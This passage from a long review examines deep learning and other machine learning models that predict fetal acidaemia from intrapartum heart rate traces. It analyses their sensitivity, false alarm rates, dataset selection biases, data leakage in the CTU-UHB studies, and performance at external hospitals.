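The full Oxford archive had 58,748 births, but the researchers could use only those with a valid cord pH. Clinicians decided case by case whether to test cord blood. They tested it in about 65% of monitored births, and tended to do so when something had gone wrong. In the OxSys data, half of the births with cord results were operative, compared with 40% in the wider group. The study data therefore contain a higher proportion of difficult labours than an ordinary ward would see, which probably makes clinicians' false alarm rate look higher than it was across all births.

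*Self-supervised learning* can use traces from births without cord results, because the network first learns the general structure of traces by reconstructing missing or altered parts of them, which requires no outcome labels. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model* (2026) describes a network that trained in this way on unlabelled recordings before a second network learned to detect acidosis. This helps with the shortage of training data, but researchers still need outcomes to test the trained system.

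The main test also left out babies with a pH from 7.05 to just under 7.15, who made up about one in six of the births set aside for testing. Doctors can't exclude these babies in practice because they don't know the pH in advance. OxSys flagged 25% of them, compared with 14% of healthy babies. If the network also flagged 25% of them, the share of its alerts that were for babies with a pH below 7.05 would fall from 13% to about 10%.

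The third and most troubling omission concerns babies who died, had encephalopathy or needed intensive resuscitation although their pH was 7.05 or above. Petrozziello and colleagues tested the network separately on 40 of these babies. It detected about 20%, compared with 33% for clinicians and 45% for OxSys 1.5. Since the network also flagged 15% of healthy babies, it was hardly better than chance for this group. The researchers say their deep learning models are not suitable for detecting severe injury without acidaemia.

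More than half of the severely compromised babies with a cord pH seem to have had a reading of 7.05 or above. Forty such babies in a 15% sample suggest about 270 in the full data, and Georgieva and colleagues count 473 severely compromised babies in the entire archive, including those without cord results. This estimate fits the Danish data, in which about half of the babies with severe outcomes had a pH of at least 7.20.

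Some of the babies with the most serious injuries may not have been short of oxygen in labour, so even a perfect program might miss them. But clinicians and OxSys both detected more of these babies than the network did, so at least some were detectable. Across both test groups, the network detected about 103 of 220 babies and clinicians detected 69. A hospital that replaced clinical judgement with the network would find more babies overall but would miss some of the most seriously injured babies that clinicians would have found.

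Petrozziello and colleagues suggest that OxSys did better because it uses clinical risk factors and reads the trace from the start, so it can pick up an injury that was already present when monitoring began. The network reads only the last hour and is not given information about meconium or pre-eclampsia. OxSys may also have had an unfair advantage, because its designers had set its thresholds on births from the same archive between 2000 and 2011, which probably included many of these 40 babies. Even if an alarm correctly detects an injury that happened before labour, doctors may have nothing left to prevent.

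The Oxford team concluded that the best way forward was to combine deep learning with clinical knowledge. Mendis, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) built such a model in Melbourne, described in *Fusing Tabular Features and Deep Learning for Fetal Heart Rate Analysis*. A residual network processes the heart rate, and a second network processes clinical information about the mother and baby. The model is still trained to predict a cord pH below 7.05, so adding clinical information does not by itself enable it to detect injury without acidaemia. The INFANT Centre's *AI4LIFE* describes a project in Cork with a different target. Its tool will combine traces with clinical data from 2019 to 2025 to identify babies at risk of encephalopathy from oxygen shortage.

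### Why the last hour may be too late

In the Oxford archive, 86% of traces ended within ten minutes of birth, so a network that reads the last hour of the trace gives its score when the baby is about to be born or, in some cases, when doctors are already operating. It can use signs that appear only in the final minutes, which are the easiest to link to the pH at birth but the least useful for preventing harm. The 53% sensitivity reflects how much information the last hour of the trace contains, not how many babies an alert could have helped.

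Petrozziello and colleagues recognised this and built a second version, which they call stacked. One network reads the last hour of the first stage of labour and estimates the probability that the baby is compromised. A second network takes that probability as an extra input when it reads the last 30 minutes of the second stage, so it can treat a baby who was already struggling before the second stage differently from one who was well. If the baby was born by caesarean in the first stage, the first network's probability is the final result.

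| Part of labour | AUC | Sensitivity when 15% of healthy babies are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last 60 minutes of the trace, either stage | 0.76 | 53% |
| Stacked: first-stage score plus last 30 minutes of second stage | 0.74 | 47% |
| Last 30 minutes of second stage only | 0.70 | 42% |

Adding the first-stage score gave better results than the second-stage network alone, so earlier parts of labour contain useful information. But the stacked version did slightly worse than the simple one, perhaps because it skipped the beginning of any second stage longer than half an hour. The first-stage network was less accurate on its own, which is partly unavoidable because a baby can be well in the first stage and become short of oxygen later.

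OxSys gives a better idea of how much warning is possible, because Georgieva and colleagues counted only alarms at least 15 minutes before birth. In the first stage of labour, requiring an hour's warning would have made little difference to its results. In the second stage, only 45% of alarms came at least 45 minutes before birth, and 25% at least an hour before. Among babies with severe outcomes, about 40% of alarms came more than five hours before birth. Some of these may have been valuable early warnings, but others may have been signs of an old injury or false alarms in babies who happened to become ill later.

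Training a model on the last hour of labour and using it earlier is also a problem because traces change as labour goes on. In *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy*, Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured 88 features of the trace over the last 12 hours of labour in 25,197 vaginal births at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in the United States. All 88 changed as birth approached. Forty were linked to the baby's outcome, and 26 of these links were stronger once the researchers accounted for the time remaining before birth. A pattern that is common and harmless shortly before birth may be more worrying six hours earlier, and a model trained only on the last hour can't learn the difference.

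The time remaining before birth is known only after the birth, so a program used on a ward would need a substitute, such as the time since labour began. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues also left out caesareans, because the doctor decides when those labours end. Excluding them makes the timing easier to interpret but removes many of the babies for whom an early warning would matter most.

### Whole labours in babies who needed cooling

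Two American teams have analysed entire labours and used brain injury as the outcome instead of pH alone. Both used older machine learning methods rather than deep networks.

*Longitudinal fetal heart rate analysis identifies neonates with metabolic acidemia* (Silva, Joiner and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 babies who qualified for therapeutic hypothermia with 22 who did not. Most of the researchers were at the University of Florida, and one was at Mount Sinai in New York. All 44 babies had a pH of 7.15 or below or a base deficit of at least 10. The two groups had similar pH and base deficit, but only the first had signs of encephalopathy. The study therefore tested whether the trace can distinguish acidaemic babies with a brain injury from those without one, which cord blood could not do here. The team excluded babies who had a sudden emergency in labour.

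The program divides each labour into overlapping 90-minute windows. An isolation forest first looks for unusual windows by splitting the data repeatedly at random points. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits must be unlike the others. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to label windows as normal or abnormal. On average, 73.3% of the windows were abnormal in the babies who needed cooling, compared with 4.9% in the others. An earlier report on the same comparison, by Silva, Qezelbash-Chamak and colleagues (2025), in *Poster Session 3*, gives an accuracy of 100%, which means the program missed none of the 22 injured babies and wrongly flagged none of the 22 controls.

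Such a clean separation is hard to believe, given how much the traces of injured and uninjured babies overlap in larger studies. With 22 babies in a group, even a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 85%. The team also chose the 90-minute window because it gave the best results on these babies. If windows from the same baby appeared in both the training and the test data, the program could have learned to recognise individual babies rather than signs of injury. Only a test on babies whose traces were not used to develop the program could settle this.

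Even if the result holds up, it does not provide a false alarm rate for a labour ward, because every control baby was acidaemic and the study had no healthy babies to flag by mistake. It also does not show how many hours of warning a ward would get. The share of abnormal windows in a whole labour is known only after labour ends, and a ward would need a rule for raising an alarm during labour. If abnormal windows filled nearly three-quarters of labour, they must often have begun early. That could leave plenty of time to act, but it could also mean that some of the babies were already unwell when labour started.

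A much larger study by Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Poster Session 2*, reports both missing figures. It covered 37,522 births, including 342 babies with encephalopathy from oxygen shortage. Their random forest used 86 features of the trace, measured in 20-minute segments throughout labour, which could last up to 72 hours. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 27.3% of healthy babies, the same share as had an emergency caesarean.

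| | Without time since labour began | With time since labour began |
|---|---|---|
| Injured babies detected one hour before birth | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Injured babies detected three hours before birth | 38.2% | 43.5% |
| Median time of detection before birth | 5.3 hours | 6.0 hours |

Including the length of labour as an input improved the model's performance slightly but consistently. Doctors had performed emergency caesareans for 44.7% of the injured babies, and the model identified more of these babies than doctors had, at the same false alarm rate. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the Oxford one.

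The encouraging six-hour median covers only the babies whom the model detected. More than half of the injured babies were still undetected three hours before birth. Some early detections were probably luck, since a model that flags 27% of healthy babies at some point in labour will also flag some injured ones by chance. The outcome is also still tied to acidaemia. In their 2025 study, the researchers required a pH below 7.00 or a base deficit of at least 10 before they attributed encephalopathy to oxygen shortage in labour. If they kept that definition, the results do not cover the injured babies whom the Oxford network missed.

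The false alarms would be a heavy burden on an ordinary ward, where this kind of encephalopathy is much rarer than in the study. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues put its incidence in developed countries at 1.3 to 1.7 per 1,000 births. At 1.5 per 1,000, 10,000 births would include 15 affected babies. By an hour before birth, the model would have detected about eight of them. Over the course of labour, it would also flag about 2,700 babies without encephalopathy, more than 300 for each affected baby detected.

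## False alarms in the Pennsylvania study

At the sensitivity and specificity reported in *Intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate monitoring to predict acidemia at birth* (McCoy, Levine and colleagues, 2024), a model built mainly at the University of Pennsylvania would raise about 21 false alarms for every acidaemic baby it found. The model still ranks babies well by risk, with an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a cord pH below 7.05. The Oxford network had an AUC of 0.76 for the same cut-off on an easier test, which left out babies with a pH just above 7.05, so the newer model seems to be a real improvement.

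### The 10,182 traces

The team started with 124,777 recordings made between 2006 and 2020 in a large academic health system. It kept the 77,132 that had less than 30% of the signal missing in the final hour, and could match 21,041 of these to a cord blood result. The final data set was the 10,182 traces, 8% of the original recordings, that ended within 30 minutes of the time on the result.

This selection leaves out some babies whom a ward would still have to monitor, especially those with poor signals. It may also leave out some caesareans, if staff disconnected the monitor well before the birth. But the share of acidaemic babies looks realistic. The pH was below 7.20 in 20.9% of babies, below 7.15 in 9.1%, below 7.10 in 3.3% and below 7.05 in 1.3%. These rates are only somewhat lower than the Danish and INFANT figures.

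McCoy and colleagues put the same proportion of acidaemic babies in the training and test sets, so the test set kept the natural base rate. They compared six deep learning architectures. The training and test sets together included only about 132 babies with a pH below 7.05. If the team held back a fifth of the births for testing, the test set would include about 26 of those babies. A measured sensitivity of 79% would then be compatible with a true value from about 60% to 90%. With so few cases, small differences between the six architectures could easily be due to chance.

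### Why base excess raises the AUC

The AUC fell as the definition of acidaemia became looser, from 0.85 at a pH below 7.05 to 0.75 at a pH below 7.20. This is expected, because a baby with a pH of 7.19 has probably had much the same labour as one with a pH of 7.21, but the 7.20 cut-off puts them in different groups. Babies with a pH below 7.05 differ more from the rest.

The team also tried a stricter outcome that combined pH with base excess (a base excess below −10 is the same as a base deficit above 10). The AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.89 for babies with a pH below 7.05, and from 0.75 to 0.87 for those with a pH below 7.20.

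The likely reason is that carbon dioxide can build up in the last few minutes before birth, so it may lower the pH of a baby whose trace was normal for most of labour. Lactic acid usually takes longer to build up, so signs of trouble have more time to appear in the heart rate. Requiring a low base excess removes from the affected group many babies who had only a brief rise in carbon dioxide. The improvement is larger at 7.20 because that cut-off includes many more mild and short-lived cases. Varisco and colleagues note that most researchers don't separate the two kinds of acidaemia, partly because they are hard to tell apart in clinical practice.

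### The count in 10,000 labours

For a pH below 7.05, the Pennsylvania model had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%. At the study's base rate of 1.3%, 10,000 labours would include 130 affected babies. The model would flag about 103 of them and miss 27. It would also flag about 2,170 of the 9,870 unaffected babies, so

$$PPV = \frac{0.79\times 0.013}{0.79\times 0.013+0.22\times 0.987}\approx 4.5\%$$

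An alert would raise a baby's estimated risk of acidaemia from 1.3% to 4.5%, so more than 95% of alerts would be false. Without an alert, the estimated risk would fall to about 0.35%. A hospital with 5,000 monitored labours a year would get about three alerts a day, of which about one a week would be correct. These figures assume one score per baby at the end of labour. Repeated scoring would add false alarms, as with the Oxford network.

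Higher sensitivity would do little to reduce the number of false alarms per affected baby found. Even if the model found all 130 affected babies, it would still raise 17 false alarms for each one. Reducing that to one false alarm at the current sensitivity of 79% would require a specificity of about 99%. A model with that sensitivity and specificity would have an AUC of about 0.99.

In Cahill's cohort, the combination of hand-measured features that included deceleration area had a sensitivity of only 65% at almost the same specificity as the network. The comparison is rough because the cohorts and pH cut-offs differ. If it holds, the network would detect 14 more of every 100 acidaemic babies with about the same number of false alarms. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the PPV would still be around 5%.

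A hospital could choose a different operating point. The next table gives estimated results for the same 10,000 labours. The 78% row uses the reported figures. The other rows are calculated by assuming that the scores of affected and unaffected babies follow bell-shaped distributions with an AUC of 0.85.

| Specificity | Affected babies found (of 130) | Affected babies missed | Unaffected babies flagged (of 9,870) | False alarms per baby found |
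|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 121 | 9 | 4,935 | 41 |
| 78% | 103 | 27 | 2,170 | 21 |
| 90% | 74 | 56 | 990 | 13 |
| 95% | 56 | 74 | 490 | 9 |
| 99% | 25 | 105 | 100 | 4 |

All five rows describe a model with roughly the same AUC. At one extreme, it misses few affected babies but flags half of all healthy ones. At the other, about one in five of its alerts is correct, but it misses four out of five affected babies.

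The area under the precision-recall curve shows this problem more clearly. It was only 0.12 to 0.13, which means that precision (PPV) averages about one in eight across all levels of sensitivity. If the hospital had ten times as many healthy babies, the AUC would stay the same, but there would be ten times as many false alarms and precision would fall sharply. The Korean network's area of 0.625 is not directly comparable, because abnormal segments were far more common in its data. Guessing would score 0.013 on the Pennsylvania data, and the Pennsylvania model scores nearly ten times that.

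Changing the definition of acidaemia also changes the number of false alarms. At a pH cut-off of 7.20, 2,090 of the 10,000 babies would count as affected. With an AUC of 0.75 and the same 78% specificity, the model would flag about 1,200 of them, along with about 1,740 unaffected babies. The PPV would be about 41%, about nine times the PPV at 7.05, although the model is worse at ranking babies by this definition. Most of the additional correct alerts would be for babies with mild acidaemia, who usually do well.

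The base excess criterion has the opposite effect. About half of the INFANT babies with a pH below 7.05 also had a base deficit of 12 or more. If the stricter outcome halved the base rate here too, 65 babies in 10,000 would be affected. At 78% specificity, a model with an AUC of 0.89 would find about 54 of them and raise about 2,190 false alarms, or about 40 for each baby found. The stricter outcome would raise both the AUC and the proportion of alarms that are false.

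### A balanced test set at Cedars-Sinai

Some studies test on equal numbers of affected and unaffected babies, which hides the base rate. Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Poster Session 1*, describe a convolutional network from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles that predicts a pH below 7.20 or a one-minute Apgar score below 7. Of the 62,299 births that met their criteria, 5,423 (8.7%) had this outcome. They tested the network on 50 samples, balanced between the two groups, and its AUC was 0.83. They conclude that deep learning can accurately predict acidaemia.

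Balancing the test set does not bias the AUC, but it inflates the PPV, as in the Skåne sample. At 90% specificity, a model with this AUC would have a sensitivity of about 53%. Its PPV would be 84% in the balanced test set and 33% among all 62,299 births. With only 50 test samples, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.95, so the margin of 0.01 that Breda and colleagues give can't include this uncertainty.

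The outcome labels are also uneven, because only 6,379 of the babies had a pH result. Of those results, 3,391 (53%) were below 7.20, compared with 20.9% in the Pennsylvania data. Staff at Cedars-Sinai probably tested cord blood mainly when they were worried about the baby. For nearly nine in ten births, the label depended on the Apgar score alone, so a baby with a low pH but a good Apgar score would count as healthy. The data include only vaginal births, because few caesareans had a good enough signal in the last 30 minutes.

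### Three figures that do not fit together

The most eye-catching result in the Pennsylvania study is for a pH below 7.15. McCoy and colleagues report that at a PPV of 30%, the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 48%. These three figures can't all describe the same operating point at the study's base rate of 9.1%:

$$PPV = \frac{0.90\times 0.091}{0.90\times 0.091+0.52\times 0.909}\approx 15\%$$

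The figures fit much better if sensitivity and specificity have been swapped.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Affected babies found (of 910) | Affected babies missed | Unaffected babies flagged (of 9,090) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 48%, as published | 819 | 91 | 4,727 | 15% |
| 48% and 90%, swapped | 437 | 473 | 909 | 32% |
| 90% and 79%, needed for a PPV of 30% | 819 | 91 | 1,911 | 30% |

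The combination in the last row would require an AUC of about 0.93, which is higher than any the team reports. A swap is more likely than the other possible explanation, that the published figures belong to the 7.20 cut-off, though only the team's data could confirm a swap. The base rate at that cut-off is 20.9%, so a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 48% would give a PPV of 31%. But the AUC reported for that cut-off is 0.75, and a model with that AUC would have a specificity of only about 37% at 90% sensitivity.

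As published, the figures mean that the model misses one in ten affected babies and flags more than half of the healthy ones. If sensitivity and specificity were swapped, it would miss more than half of the affected babies and flag one in ten healthy ones. Someone who noticed only the 90% sensitivity and the 30% PPV would expect a much better model than either version describes. The abstract in the January 2025 issue of the journal repeats the three figures without a correction.

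### What a false alarm costs

The effect of a false alarm depends on what staff do next. If a midwife looks at the trace, decides that the baby is well and carries on, it takes a few minutes and perhaps worries the mother. But frequent false alarms may also make staff slower to respond to later alarms.

Treatments tried before surgery can also have drawbacks. Turning the mother on her side is harmless, but giving fluids through a drip carries a risk of fluid overload, and reducing oxytocin can slow labour. ACOG therefore advises doctors to start with remedies that don't slow labour when it is progressing well.

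In many countries, doctors can check an alarm by testing blood from the baby's scalp, as they did in about a tenth of labours in INFANT. The test is uncomfortable for the mother and takes time, but it can prevent an unnecessary operation. According to ACOG, American hospitals generally don't do it. Doctors there often stimulate the baby's scalp instead and look for a rise in heart rate, but a 2023 Cochrane review found no clear evidence that this is a safe or effective way to check the baby's condition. A false alarm may therefore be harder to rule out in the United States.

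The most serious harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary caesarean, which carries surgical risks for the mother and can complicate later pregnancies. Worrying traces already account for 27.3% of first caesareans in the United States. If one in ten of the model's false alarms led to an unnecessary caesarean, there would be about 217 extra operations per 10,000 labours. Continuous CTG caused a similar increase, 230 per 10,000 births, in trials comparing it with intermittent listening.

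These operations might be more common in some groups of women than in others. ACOG reports that Asian, Hispanic and Black women in the United States are more likely than White women to have a caesarean, and that doctors more often give a worrying trace as the reason for unplanned caesareans in Black and Hispanic women. A hospital that introduced alerts would need to check whether false alarms led to surgery more often in these groups.

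A missed case can do far more harm than a false alarm, since the baby may die or have a lasting brain injury. But most babies with a pH below 7.05 recover, and staff may already be worried about some of the babies the model misses. The 103 babies found and 27 missed in the calculation therefore don't show how many injuries the model would prevent or fail to prevent.

### Which error rates might be acceptable

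Weighing these costs gives a simple rule for when to respond to an alert. Let $B$ be the benefit of responding when a baby is affected, $H$ the harm of responding when a baby is not, and $r$ the baby's risk. Responding does more good than harm on average if

$$r > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

A risk of 1% or 2% may be enough to justify a second look at the trace, because $H$ is tiny. The risk would have to be much higher to justify an emergency caesarean.

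The alert threshold should be judged by the risk of a baby just above it, because moving the threshold slightly affects only babies near it. This risk is lower than the PPV, which is an average over all flagged babies, including those with the highest scores. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a baby just above the threshold in the 78% row would have a risk of about 1.4%, barely above the average for all babies. Flagging such babies makes sense only if helping one affected baby is worth about 70 unnecessary responses. Many clinicians might accept that if the response is a second look, but few would if it is surgery.

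If doctors instead required a risk of at least 10% before treating an alert as a reason to operate, the model would flag only about 31 of the 130 acidaemic babies, along with about 140 unaffected ones. A ward could use a low threshold to prompt a check and a high one to call a senior doctor, but the high-threshold alert would still miss most acidaemic babies.

The project behind the Pennsylvania model aims to tell distress that warrants an emergency caesarean from a false alarm that doctors can safely ignore, according to Cava Lab's *AI-EFM*. That requires a high PPV before doctors operate and a very low risk among the babies they leave alone. The published results come from births in general, but doctors face this decision mainly when the trace already looks worrying. The model would probably do less well within that group, because obviously normal traces would no longer count towards its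 results.

*Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Acidemia Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring Recording Parameters* describes a random forest tested on 378 babies at Miguel Servet University Hospital in Spain, with two controls for each baby whose pH was below 7.10. At a cut-off of 33%, the model would miss 5% of acidaemic babies and avoid 46% of unnecessary caesareans. If that means 46% of the unaffected babies scored below the cut-off, the model would still flag the other 54%. At the Pennsylvania base rate of 3.3% for a pH below 7.10, that would mean about 5,220 false alarms in 10,000 labours, or 17 for each acidaemic baby found. The number of caesareans avoided also depends on what doctors would have done without the model. If they would not have operated on most of these women, there were far fewer caesareans to avoid, and some of the 5,220 false alarms could lead to new ones.

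## What happens when a model is tested at another hospital

The Pennsylvania error rates come from the same health system that supplied the model's training data. In that system, McCoy and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.89, depending on the definition of acidaemia. On recordings from a hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, its AUC was 0.72, or 0.76 after extra training. Other researchers report AUCs as high as 0.98 for models built and tested on the same Czech recordings, but the network that scored 0.98 had been trained on near-copies of its test cases. The figures of 0.72 and 0.76 are therefore a better guide to how a model would perform at a new hospital.

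### How the Czech dataset was made

The dataset, CTU-UHB, is named after the Czech Technical University and University Hospital Brno. In *Open access intrapartum CTG database* (2014), Chudáček, Spilka and colleagues reviewed 22 earlier studies of computer analysis, which used between 47 and 7,568 cases. Researchers had defined an affected baby in so many different ways that nobody could compare their results. Chudáček and colleagues therefore published 552 recordings that any researcher could use, with the full heart rate and contraction signals and a cord pH for every baby.

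This dataset of 552 births was the first open one of its kind, and researchers still depend on it. Google's team used it, as did several of the groups that trained networks to find decelerations. *MIRF-Net*, a 2026 paper on combining traces with clinical information, uses it too. Private hospital datasets are often larger, but *Cardiotocography Signal Abnormality Detection based on Deep Unsupervised Models* (2022) points out that outsiders can't use them to reproduce a result.

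The 552 births are not a typical sample. Chudáček and colleagues chose them from 9,164 recordings made between April 2010 and August 2012. They kept only single babies born at term, with no known disease that could affect the trace, after a second stage of labour lasting no more than 30 minutes. Each recording covers at most the last 90 minutes before birth. Most births were vaginal, but the team added all 16 suitable caesareans with a pH of 7.05 or below to get more affected babies, and 30 randomly chosen caesareans with normal outcomes for comparison.

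As a result, 40 of the 552 babies (7.2%) had a pH below 7.05, compared with 1.3% in Pennsylvania. Some papers report 44, probably because they include babies at exactly 7.05. Chudáček and colleagues warn users about this bias, which raises PPV. A model that detected 60% of affected babies and flagged 15% of the others would have a PPV of 24% in CTU-UHB but only 5% at the Pennsylvania base rate. The dataset also contains no babies with seizures or with encephalopathy from oxygen shortage, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model detects brain injury.

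The selection rules also created clues unrelated to the baby's heart. The team required at least 40 minutes of recording from the first stage of labour, but accepted 30 minutes if the pH was 7.15 or below, so a recording with 35 minutes of first stage must come from a baby with a low pH. A network could also gain accuracy by detecting that a recording has no second stage, because, using the count of 44 acidaemic babies, about 35% of the babies born by caesarean were acidaemic, compared with 6% of those born vaginally. Neither clue would help on an ordinary ward, and a good AUC on CTU-UHB doesn't show whether a network has used them.

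### How a network can score 0.98

The 0.98 comes from Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *DeepFHR*, who trained a convolutional network to detect a pH below 7.15. Of the 552 babies, 105 had a pH that low. They converted each heart rate trace into an image with a wavelet transform, which shows how strongly the heart rate fluctuates at different speeds over time. To get more training data, they made six versions of each image using different settings, giving 3,312 images in all.

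They then divided the images at random into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. This is called ten-fold cross-validation, and it is a sound method if all the images from one birth stay in the same part. Zhao and colleagues describe splitting the images rather than the births. For any test image, the chance that all five of its sister images were also in the test part is about

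$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

Of the 3,312 images, the expected number with no other version in the training set is 0.03, so the network had almost certainly trained on another version of every trace in the test. It could score well by recognising the trace and recalling its label, without learning anything about acidaemia that would apply to a new baby. This is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches a model before the test.

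Zhao and colleagues also used the same ten parts to choose the network's settings and to report its performance. They tried different filter sizes, numbers of filters, lengths of training and image sizes, and kept the best. The AUC rose from 0.77 with 16 by 16 pixel images to 0.98 with 64 by 64 pixel images. Sharper images may contain more information about the baby, but they also make individual traces easier to recognise.

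The paper's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are also slightly inconsistent, so at least one of them must be wrong. The paper treats normal births as the positive class, so in the usual terms it reports a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 98.2%. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two and must fall between them, at about 97.6% here, but the paper reports 98.3%.

An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues cite used the same dataset and the same kind of transform with an older classifier, and reached only 63% and 66% on the two measures. Zhao and colleagues attribute their improvement to the deep network, but the way they split the images is at least as likely an explanation.

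### Other ways to inflate a result

Cutting each recording into short windows carries the same risk as making several images of it. *Modelling Segmented Cardiotocography Time-Series Signals Using One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained on windows of the Czech traces. This is a reasonable way to get more examples from 552 births, provided that all the windows from one birth stay together in either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring windows share a baseline, a monitor and often the same pattern of decelerations, so a network trained on one can easily identify the next.

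Creating artificial cases can also cause leakage. With 40 affected babies and 512 others, many researchers balance the groups by generating extra affected cases. A common method, known as SMOTE, picks a real case $x_i$ and a similar one $x_j$, and places a new case somewhere between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Balancing CTU-UHB in this way would take 472 artificial cases, almost 12 for every real one. If researchers generate them before splitting the data, the test set will contain artificial cases blended from the data of babies in the training set, and most of its affected cases will be artificial. The safe order is to split the data first, add artificial cases only to the training set, and test on real births, with affected babies at their natural frequency.

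Choosing the best of many models by their scores on the test set inflates the result, even when no baby is in both the training and test sets. A fifth of CTU-UHB contains about eight babies with a pH below 7.05 and 102 others. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a model, each with a true AUC of 0.75. With so few affected babies, the measured AUCs would vary by about 0.10 either way, and if they varied independently, the best of the twenty would typically score above 0.9 by chance. In practice, the versions are tested on the same babies, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is usually smaller. Teams can avoid the problem by choosing between versions on a separate validation set and using the test set only once. *Cardiotocography Signal Abnormality Detection based on Deep Unsupervised Models* reports that some earlier studies gave results for their training and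 validation data instead of a test set.

Accuracy is misleading here too, since a program that flagged nobody in CTU-UHB would score 93% at a pH cut-off of 7.05.

Leakage does not explain every very high score. Zhou and colleagues, whose network learned FIGO categories from Chinese traces, report an AUC of 0.988 on CTU-UHB and describe the test as external. Their accuracy and F1 score correspond to finding about 91% of acidaemic babies and flagging 4% of the others. The AUC is higher than the 0.973 they obtained at their own hospital and far above the 0.65 to 0.74 that their comparison table lists for other teams on CTU-UHB. An independent team needs to confirm this result before anyone relies on it.

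### The UCI table

Many papers report near-perfect results on another public dataset, from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It covers 2,126 recordings but, as Chudáček and colleagues note, does not include the heart rate signals. Each recording is a row of 23 features based on the FIGO guidelines. According to *The OxMat dataset* (Davis Jones, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a program processed the recordings, and three obstetricians then assigned each one a pattern and one of three fetal states.

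Software trained on this table works from features that another program has already measured from the trace. That measurement is the difficult part, and it includes recognising decelerations, which GE's detector and INFANT's software often failed to do. To use the trained software on a ward, a hospital would also need a program that measured every feature in the same way.

The labels make the task even easier. An obstetrician may call a trace pathological because it has long decelerations and low variability, and the table contains measurements of these same signs. A model can therefore score well by learning the obstetricians' rules. It has no cord pH or other record of the baby's condition to learn from, so even a perfect score would show only that its output matched the judgement of three obstetricians.

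Davis Jones and colleagues describe a team that combined several standard machine learning methods and reached 95.4% accuracy on the UCI data. The same approach reached 92.0% on 16,355 Chinese recordings. Obstetricians had labelled both sets of recordings, so the second result is no better evidence than the first that the approach can detect babies short of oxygen.

### How networks from elsewhere did

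Petrozziello and colleagues tested the Oxford network on three outside sets of recordings. Two were the Lyon and Brno sets from a 2017 workshop, for which hospitals in Lyon, Brno and Oxford each supplied recordings of 100 births, including 20 with a pH below 7.05. The team left out the Oxford births to keep the test independent. The third set, CTU-UHB, also comes from Brno but shares no births with the workshop set.

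| Test data | Affected babies | AUC | Sensitivity when 15% of unaffected babies are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, main test | 180 of 4,429 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Lyon, workshop | 20 of 100 | 0.92 | 78% |
| Brno, workshop | 20 of 100 | 0.82 | 55% |
| CTU-UHB | 40 of 552 | 0.81 | 58% |

The network seems to have done better on births from outside Oxford than on those from Oxford, although models usually do worse at a new hospital. The choice of births probably explains much of this. *DeepCTG® 1.0*, which describes an earlier model that used the same workshop data, gives the pH of the unaffected babies as 7.25 to 7.30. No babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.25 were included, so the network was not tested on those who are hardest to classify. The workshop organisers also required long recordings that ended within ten minutes of birth and had less than 15% of the signal missing, but a ward cannot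 select its births or recordings in this way.

The comparison with older programs on the same births is more informative. In Lyon, four earlier algorithms had a median sensitivity of 77.5% while flagging 24% of unaffected babies. In Brno, their median sensitivity was 55% while flagging 28.5%. The Oxford network matched both sensitivities while flagging 15%. On CTU-UHB, it found 58% of affected babies while flagging 14% of unaffected ones. An earlier method found only 40% of affected babies, even though its developers had not kept the Czech births strictly separate for testing. These results are good evidence that the network learned something that applies outside Oxford.

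However, the team set the false alarm rate separately for each dataset by choosing a threshold after seeing which babies were affected. A new hospital would have to start with the Oxford threshold, which might flag 8% of its healthy babies or 30%. The results therefore show how well the network ranks Czech and French babies by risk, but not how many alarms it would raise when first used in Brno or Lyon.

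*Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms* reports a less successful test at another hospital. CTG-net, a network trained at Keio University Hospital in Japan, had an AUC of 0.71 on later births at the same hospital and 0.68 on the Czech births in CTU-UHB. Only 78 of the 552 Czech births met the team's criteria, and 26 of those were abnormal by its definition. The paper gives the 0.68 a margin of 0.03, which measures how much the result varied when the team retrained the network from different random starting points. With only 26 abnormal cases, the uncertainty from the choice of babies is about four times as large, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.81.

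The Pennsylvania result has the same limitation. If the test used all 552 births and a pH cut-off of 7.05, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.63 to 0.81 for Pennsylvania's AUC of 0.72 and about 0.73 to 0.89 for Oxford's 0.81. These intervals overlap, so the Czech data don't show which model works better at a new hospital, but both intervals exclude 0.98.

At a specificity of 85%, and assuming the model's scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.72 means finding about 42% of affected babies, and an AUC of 0.76 means finding about 49%. With the extra training, the model would find about seven more of every 100 affected babies. But that training required Czech outcome data, and another hospital would have to collect its own before it could benefit.

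### Five centres in turn

In *DeepCTG® 2.0*, Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and colleagues (2025) combined 27,662 births from five centres to include more affected babies. Of these babies, 464 had severe acidaemia (by their definition, a pH below 7.05) and 3,457 had moderate acidaemia (a pH between 7.05 and 7.20). Varisco and colleagues report that CTU-UHB was one of the five datasets.

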